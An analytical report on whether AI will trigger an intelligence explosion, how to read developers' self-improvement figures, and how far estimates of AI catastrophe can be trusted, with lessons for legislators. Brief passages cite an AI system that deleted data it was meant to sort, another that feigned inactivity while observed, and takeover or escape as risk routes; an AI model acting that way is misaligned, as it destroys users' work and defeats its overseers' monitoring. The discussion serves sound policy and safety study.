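In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would build a better machine, which would build a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a more detailed version:

1. AI systems will become able to do almost all the mental work of research.
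2. From then on, the total research effort of AI systems will grow much faster than that of people.
3. Some of this effort will go into improving AI, which may make it grow faster still.
4. The extra research will speed up technology as a whole, perhaps tenfold or more.

The second step is based on recent trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models has grown about 2.5 times a year, so developers can run 25 times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The AI trend will probably slow as electricity and chips run short, so the paper includes a conservative case in which training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own development. In that case, research effort by AI still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

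For the fourth step, they use a standard model from growth economics, in which technology improves each year at a rate proportional to

*S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4),

where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The first exponent is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The second is negative because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. To fit a century of such progress into a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold. The ten million-fold growth of the conservative case would produce more than 300 years' worth.

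This model assumes that thinking can replace laboratory work, but a drug trial takes time no matter how capable its designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, that simulations can replace some experiments in other fields, and that AI could plan the rest much better. They also describe a variant of the model in which extra researchers soon run out of experiments to do in parallel. There, ten million times as much research effort raises the growth of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that progress would then not clearly speed up tenfold. They still think it more likely than not that a century of progress will happen in a decade, starting soon after AI matches human researchers.

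Robots could extend the process to industry. If each automated factory could build another in two years, and three-quarters of them did so, their number would double about every two and a half years. A country that waived its planning rules could then outgrow all the others, so a government that regulated alone would risk falling behind.

### Whether better AI would keep producing better AI

The third step is the most disputed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach human level. He rejects the claim that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence because fast growth often stops. In 1960, for example, a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026,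 but population growth has since slowed.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but to less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014 only because companies did far more research as that research became 18 times less productive. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. An AI researcher might work faster, but the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find.

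Whether this stops an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that a doubling of their performance doubles the research they get done, and that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles their performance *r* times.

| *r* | Research needed for each doubling of performance | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much as the last | 0.7 times as long as the last |
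| 1 | Twice as much | Equally long |
| 0.5 | Four times as much | Twice as long |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but in the first row AI's ability to do research grows even faster. Diminishing returns therefore rule out acceleration only if *r* is below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that *r* appears to be above 1 in several areas of software, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. But the estimates of *r* come from decades when researchers' computing power was also growing, so they may exaggerate what research could achieve on the same hardware.

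In the first row, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, which cannot happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation of AI took at least a month to train and test, that condition would fail. But the essay also identifies forms of growth that are faster than exponential and never reach infinity, and these could still be much too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

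Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made much faster but the last tenth cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could become vastly more intelligent within weeks, but a weak one to the idea of a century of progress in a decade, which requires a tenfold speed-up. If only four-fifths of the process could be accelerated, the whole process could become at most five times faster, and a legislature would still struggle to keep up.

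His remaining objections concern physical limits and the measurement of intelligence. Transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom. In chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains. Chips have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would say that computers are 33 million times as intelligent. Instead of measuring intelligence, MacAskill and Moorhouse count how many human researchers would be needed to do the work AI does. This requires them to assume that a million copies of a model are about as useful as a million researchers, and they accept that others may disagree.

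Slower growth would weaken the case for acting now. Rivals and governments would have more time to respond, so no single AI system or company could easily take control. Thorstad adds that safety measures designed for today's systems may not suit later ones, just as work on older, logic-based expert systems might be of little use for current models. Future legislators would also know more. These are good reasons to postpone detailed technical rules, if progress stays slow enough for someone to notice when such rules are needed.

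### What developers' figures show

A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months and could reach a month of work in three to six years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months and the horizon of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model at 16 hours or more. Growing from 16 hours to a working month, about 170 hours, would take between three and four doublings, or a little over a year at the newer rate and two years at the older one.

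The measure is least reliable at the high values that matter most. METR, the organization that runs the tests, considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in such tests are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real research. In *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR told Transformer that one such benchmark was "an early warning sign" because of the big gap between it and real AI research.

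AI companies also publish figures on their own work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These numbers suggest that AI now contributes substantially to its own development. But more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and the companies have a commercial interest in reporting impressive results.

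Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether this contribution is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if

return to research × increase in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1,

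where 6.5 is the number of index points a model gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. One extra index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, since 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

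The best available estimate is that productivity rises by about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero or even negative. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. They would have needed to become about ten times as productive to reach the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the process probably isn't self-sustaining yet. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would mean only about 4% per point.

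The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new point seems to be rising. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
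| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right and the other inputs are unchanged, the threshold is below 9%, and the process could already be self-sustaining. So the evidence is too weak to show either that a legislature has decades to act or that an explosion has begun.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could quickly get better at programming, mathematics and other tasks with answers that are easy to check, while improving slowly at work that requires judgment or physical experience. Progress could also come in spurts, because once AI has sped up the parts of AI development it is good at, the other parts would hold it back. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It still expects momentous and destabilizing social changes within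 a few years, so even sceptics of an intelligence explosion may have reason to want new rules.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they do not deny that its effects may be very large. They expect those effects to take decades because a new technology passes through stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, people and firms adopt those products, and use gradually spreads through society as organizations, habits and laws adjust. Each stage can only move so fast, and a breakthrough in the first does not remove the limits on the others.

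Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by putting electric motors into buildings designed for steam. The larger gains came only after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required different training and management.

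Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly learned to recognize cases doctors had already spotted. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because each round of learning has to happen safely on real roads, whereas a chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours.

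Evidence on use mostly supports this view so far. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a more recent survey of over 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. By comparison, a century of progress in a decade would mean growth of about 12.5% a year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model.

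Narayanan and Kapoor would predict little effect on productivity at first, but these figures are also compatible with a sudden change later, if AI becomes able to do whole jobs instead of helping with parts of them. Executives may be no better than others at foreseeing such a change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would then move on to tasks AI cannot yet do, and that each industry would still have to find out how to use AI safely.

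Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they give less weight to the speed of research. That is plausible for medical errors and unfair lending, but much less so for biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. Slow adoption gives governments time to respond to mass unemployment, because thousands of firms would have to adopt AI to cause it. But an engineered pandemic requires only one group with a sufficiently capable model, and a developer can use a new model internally long before most firms have adopted the previous one.

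### How far forecasts differ

Forecasts don't agree on a date, partly because they concern different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.

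On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the first "general AI system" was mid-2030 in February 2025. By July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, although models had improved greatly in the meantime. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but that question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that passing exams is weak evidence of being able to do a job. A system could meet that definition decades before firms reorganized around it.

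A legislature can plan without settling on one of these dates. If it thinks there is even a one-in-five chance of transformation within ten years, it has reason to prepare for that as well as for slower change. But the same uncertainty makes it unwise to adopt a rule that would do harm if the change took forty years.

### Harm that builds up slowly

A slow transformation could also be catastrophic. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a sudden event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society over time until a shock it could once have withstood makes it collapse permanently.

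Automated propaganda might make citizens distrust election results, AI-assisted cyberattacks might weaken banks and hospitals, and large-scale surveillance might discourage public criticism. Each problem might be manageable alone, but a government that most people distrusted would find it harder to deal with a banking crisis, and the crisis would reduce trust further. A moderate shock, such as a disputed election during a power failure, could then do far more damage than it would today.

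If many smaller harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, the American state acts would miss most of the build-up, because they cover only harm from a single incident. The broader European definition of systemic risk could cover much more of it. On this view, rules on disinformation, discrimination and privacy also help to prevent existential catastrophe, and people who worry about present harms have less reason to see those who worry about existential risk as rivals.

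Kasirzadeh describes a possible route to collapse but does not estimate how likely it is or explain how anyone would identify the point at which smaller harms become critical. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, so a long list of problems does not show that permanent collapse is near. The argument could also justify too much regulation, since almost any harmful use of AI might add a little to the danger. It works best as an extra reason for rules that already prevent enough ordinary harm to justify them.

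### Steam engines in 1780

The industrial revolution offers a test of what the premise can justify. Suppose the British Parliament had known in 1780, when steam engines mainly pumped water out of mines, that steam power would transform society over the next century. Should it have regulated steam engines?

Knowing that steam engines would be transformative would not, by itself, have justified banning or strictly limiting their construction. Britain would have lost much of its later income growth, and other countries could have gone ahead. A licensing system would have had to rely on what people knew about low-pressure pumping engines. It might also have protected James Watt and his partner, whose patent already kept competitors out until 1800. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that it would have been useful to imagine an industrial society at that time, but futile to try to predict electricity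 or computers.

Other measures would have made sense. Parliament could have required owners to register engines and report accidents at little cost. It could have set up an inspectorate with the power to make rules as new dangers appeared, instead of waiting until 1833 to appoint factory inspectors. It could also have given the growing industrial towns seats earlier. Manchester had no seats until 1832, so most of the people whose lives were changing fastest had little say over the laws that affected them.

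More specific knowledge would have justified more specific rules. If Parliament had known that high-pressure boilers would explode and that mills would employ young children for long hours, it could have prepared safety tests and limits on child labour. If it had known that one engine in a million might destroy a city, it would have had good reason to license every engine. But that reason would have been the danger of catastrophe, which would have applied just as well if steam had never transformed anything.

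Speed makes the biggest difference to the comparison. Regular steamboat services began in the United States in 1807, and Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852, after many fatal boiler explosions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats as an industry in which competition eroded safety until regulation forced companies to bear the cost. At ten times the speed, those 45 years of trial and error would have taken four and a half. Congress could still have passed a law in that time, but it would have had far fewer chances to correct a bad one. A legislature also can't learn by trial and error from an accident that kills most of the population.

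### Rules for a slow transformation

Many rules remain worthwhile even if transformation takes decades. Incident reports, audits and published safety frameworks are fairly cheap, and legislators can revise the requirements as they learn more. Licences for particular uses also remain worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Cruise, an aggressive developer of self-driving cars, fell behind partly because it lost its licence, while its more cautious competitor Waymo became the leader in safety. Rules against help with biological weapons are needed as soon as a model can give such help, even if the rest of the economy changes slowly.

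Limits on concentrated power also remain justified, because a company or government can become entrenched gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many users. Keeping it widely available conflicts with strict limits on release, so a legislature would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict despite the risk of concentrating power.

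If AI changes society slowly, a general pause to give institutions time to adapt loses most of its justification, because they would have that time anyway. The same is true of broad emergency powers and licences for all frontier models if the only reason for them is the speed of change. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and prefer to make society more resilient. A legislature that is unsure about the pace could pass stricter rules now that take effect only once certain conditions are met, such as AI doing a specified share of a developer's research.

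Such a trigger would need data that governments do not have. Cunningham and colleagues could find no figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They ask the companies to publish this, along with the growth in algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Adding these figures to the regular risk summaries that California already requires would take little effort and would help a legislature find out whether it has years or decades to act.

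## How far estimates of catastrophe can be trusted

The case for expensive AI rules depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A legislature with better data could learn how fast AI is improving, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The probabilities people use in cost-benefit calculations, including Ord's estimate of 10% per century, are mostly personal judgments, and some critics think governments should disregard them.

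### No precedent and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most detailed case against basing policy on such estimates. They think a government that restricts people because of a probability must be able to explain where the number came from. A forecaster could point to similar events in the past, to a theory from which the probability follows, or to a good record of earlier forecasts. They argue that all three are missing for extinction caused by AI. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

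Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents different choices might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that those are the main things we don't know.

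Even a long record may be a poor guide to the worst case. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the frequency of attacks falls in a regular way as the death toll rises. Extending this pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of about 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. But the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it by a further factor of ten million. A very slight downward curve in the trend line could make the estimate a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths, and a trend in them would describe today's systems instead of the ones people fear.

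Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones should occur. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No similar physics exists for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and political decisions. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it will need as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than those in the asteroid calculation, and the estimate doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

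### What experts and forecasters say

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only offer their judgment, and they disagree enormously. The most thorough attempt to collect their judgments was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading one another. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

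| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The difference between the medians is large enough to reverse a decision. If the risk is the same in every decade, the experts' median amounts to about 0.4% per decade and the superforecasters' to about 0.05%. A rule that costs 1% of GDP has to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points over a decade to pay for itself. That is about a fifth of the risk the experts estimate, which is a conceivable reduction, but more than the entire risk the superforecasters estimate. A reporting law that costs $100 million a year would pay for itself on either estimate if it removed a thousandth of the risk.

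Months of argument barely brought the two groups closer, and the institute noted that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. A later study compared people concerned about AI with sceptics. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives its results as 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics expected sweeping changes to happen slowly. News about AI is unlikely to settle these differences in general outlook soon.

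The tournament took place before ChatGPT appeared, so its medians reflect opinions from when AI systems were much weaker. Lohn's brief, published in May 2026, still takes its examples from the tournament and the later study. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* cites a December 2023 survey of AI researchers who do not specialize in safety, whose median estimate for extinction-level harm was 5%. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, by the law professor Tokson (2024), cites a recent survey in which most AI experts gave at least 10% for extinction or something equivalent. The two results must come from different respondents or different questions, because a median of 5% means that at most half answered 10% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such surveys, partly because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely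 to respond.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 American college graduates for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. The institute later gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or is used to. People rarely use percentages below 1%, so asking for a percentage pushes answers up, while mentioning lightning pushes them down. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. These people had no special knowledge, so the result does not show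 that experts would be as easy to sway, but it is a reason to distrust any survey that asked in only one way.

### Checking a forecaster's record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would not help governments to listen to whichever forecasters have been right most often, because success with ordinary events is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters. F always gives the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and never by more than one percentage point.

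The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). On the events where F and G differ, F does better by the Brier score by an average of 0.01²/3. Averaged over all events, his advantage is 0.01³/3, or about one three-millionth of a point per forecast. Luck causes much larger differences, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes errors near zero more heavily, it would still take about 100 million.

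These totals are so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 forecasts would then be enough. About 1,000 of these would be for events with a true probability below 1%. By G's forecasts, ten of those events should happen, but only about five would.

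A gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million, she would expect three to happen, and almost certainly none would. If 1% were right, the chance that none happened would be only about 5%. So a tournament with hundreds of questions about rare events could detect such exaggeration, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it undetectable.

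They have a stronger case when they say that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. An excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. A forecaster who is well calibrated on rare floods and bank failures would deserve more trust about AI than one who is not, but it is hard to say how much more.

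### Errors in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Within groups concerned about AI safety, a high estimate can also signal commitment. Once a forecasting tournament has published its medians, later participants may adjust those numbers only slightly, so future agreement might reflect imitation.

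They also blame the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to report a number from the upper part of her range. Whether this is a bias depends on what the number is for. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. She maximizes her expected score by reporting the average, which is about 1%. That is a hundred times the value she considers most likely, but it is the correct number for a cost-benefit calculation, because the 10% case accounts for nearly all the expected deaths.

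Estimates can also be too low. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid thinking about disasters because it distresses them. Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, writes that before ChatGPT was released, he and most of his colleagues expected capabilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. Specialists who were so wrong about the speed of progress could be equally wrong about its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to suspect underestimates less convincing than the reasons to suspect overestimates. But they leave the former aside mainly because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom.

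This choice is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about how likely an unprecedented event is. A reader commenting on their essay pointed this out, and added that if we can't tell whether the risk is high, policies should work well both if it is high and if it is negligible.

Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if forecasters were unbiased. A cost-benefit calculation needs the risk both with and without a law, but surveys usually collect only one number. The risk if nobody acts is clear for asteroids but less so for AI, because companies already try to make their systems reliable for their customers. An expert who answers 3% may be assuming that governments will pass strict laws, in which case her estimate without them would be higher. If she assumes governments will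 do nothing, 3% is the risk that a law could reduce.

### The defence of estimates

Tokson's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that extinction by AI has no precedent as a whole, but its parts do. He divides the event into three, for each of which we can look to history:

1. Someone builds AI that is more capable than people in general. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, and ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have brought sudden advances before.
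2. This AI acts against human interests. One system that was supposed to sort data deleted it all instead, and another pretended to be inactive while researchers were watching. Companies and employees also often fail to serve those they work for.
3. Humanity does not survive. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and since people came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

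Tokson shows that Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say the precedents provide no evidence on the central questions. A deleted database is some evidence of how often AI systems misread instructions. But he does not estimate the three probabilities whose product is the probability of extinction. Someone could use the same precedents to defend 50% for each, which gives a 12.5% probability of extinction, or 10% for each, which gives 0.1%.

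Splitting an event into parts can also make estimates too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, since a candidate who survives one stage has shown strengths that help in the next. The parts of an AI catastrophe may be connected in a similar way. Suppose companies are equally likely to be reckless or careful. Reckless companies have an 80% chance of building superhuman AI and an 80% chance of getting its goals wrong, while careful companies have a 20% chance of each. The average for each part is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives a 25% chance of both, but the true chance is 34%.

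Defenders of forecasting add that the alternative to numbers is words, which people understand in very different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the risk of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite her remark as evidence that officials misread numbers, and say that 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But they too need a rough number, about 0.015%, to explain what they mean. If one person says 15% and another says 0.015%, both at least know that they disagree.

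Forecasts can also track a changing danger. On Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters could draw on news of troop movements and the record of many earlier wars, and they soon learned whether they had been right. The example is therefore a good argument for forecasting cyberattacks or new AI capabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but a weak one for trusting any particular probability of extinction.

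Bengio thinks surveys of AI researchers are an important signal but not enough to determine policy, which should also rest on arguments about how AI could acquire dangerous goals. He compares the surveys with economists' long-term forecasts, which we trust to some extent because experts' intuitions contain knowledge they can't fully spell out. He is less cautious when answering the charge that fear of AI is a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. He replies that 5% is not a tiny chance. This is true, but his figure comes from the kind of survey whose reliability is in dispute.

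Tokson argues that governments have long regulated risks they could not calculate, such as climate change and genetic modification, though he admits that AI is more uncertain. He favours choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which does not require exact probabilities.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks forecasters run into problems because they use a single probability to express both randomness and ignorance. He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has one. But if you count only the evidence for a star, the answer is 1/6, because you know of only one such side. If you count every side that could have a star, the answer is 4/6, because only two are known to be blank.

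Lohn calls the 1/6 belief and the 4/6 plausibility. Both terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, an established branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If you saw all six sides, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

He suggests that experts describe the risk of an AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for it (*C*), the evidence against it (*N*) and their ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out, so two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons.

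| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25/1 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001/0.004 = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know the odds of a catastrophe as well as we know the odds of a die when we can see all its sides. If she is right, further study would achieve little, and a government should act on the 25% as an insurer would. An expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a little evidence for a catastrophe, slightly more against it, and hardly any knowledge of the question. He considers a catastrophe almost entirely plausible but gives the government no good reason to expect one. His answer supports research, testing and incident reports, which would reduce his ignorance, and delaying decisions that are hard to reverse.

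The sceptics and the concerned group, whose estimates differed by a factor of 250, might even have equal belief in a catastrophe. Belief of 0.0005 for a catastrophe and 0.4995 against it, with 0.5 uncommitted, gives a probability of 0.1%. The same belief for it, with 0.0015 against and 0.998 uncommitted, gives 25%. The two groups would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is. Nobody knows whether this is so, because the study's participants weren't asked. Lohn therefore recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

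One objection to his way of calculating the probability is that an expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], would have to call it certain, since 0.01/0.01 is 1. If we instead count half of the ignorance as evidence for the event, the second expert in the table has a probability of 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, and no longer agrees with the first. The exact match at 25% therefore depends on his formula, but we can still distinguish evidence from ignorance without it.

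Combining estimates from several experts is even harder. Suppose one expert's belief in a catastrophe is 15% and another's is 20%. The combined estimate depends on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%, and on how we handle conflicts between them.

| What the remainder means | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, with conflicting evidence discarded (Dempster's rule) | 0.042 | 0.042 |
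| Evidence against, with conflict counted as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the top row, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their combined evidence for it comes to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. In the middle row, both have strong evidence against it, so together they are more confident that it won't happen than either was alone. All three rows assume that the experts drew on separate evidence. If both had read the same articles, a method closer to averaging would be better, and would give about 17% in the middle row.

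Lohn admits that such varied results are a serious weakness, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable. He mainly wants to improve how experts explain themselves. People may quote plausibility alone, which would be misleading because it approaches 100% for any event we know almost nothing about. Lohn thinks alarming plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. That would be a mistake if the figures reflected only ignorance, because ignorance is not evidence that a particular rule would help.

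### Scenarios and underwriters

People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe often have no particular event in mind. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this a bigger obstacle than the lack of probabilities, because nobody can estimate the chance of an event they haven't thought of. They propose that one team write a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what, where and when. Insurance underwriters who did not write the story would then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine their estimates with what it knows from real events, publish the result, and commission another story.

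Part of this already happens in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers hypothetical attacks and asks how much they would have to pay. One scenario specified the place, time and wind direction for a bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Insurers can estimate the losses even though no such attack has ever happened, because they know which buildings and workers they cover in the area. But the Treasury asks mainly for losses, not probabilities, so this is a precedent for only the easier half of the procedure.

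Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst who does not write scenarios will underestimate the expected loss. If an event happens λ times a year and does average damage ξ, and the analyst notices a share π of the danger without scenarios, the underestimate is (1 − π)λξ a year. For example, if an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who notices only 40% of it underestimates the loss by $300 million a year.

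This gain depends largely on assuming that the underwriters' errors average out. Underwriters have no more data on AI catastrophes than other forecasters do, and a vivid story may frighten them. To guard against this, Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters, so that underwriters can call a terrifying story nearly impossible. They acknowledge that this fails if the underwriters are also too anxious. They also warn that imagining the end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest rules, and that a misaligned AI system might learn from published scenarios what people are prepared for.

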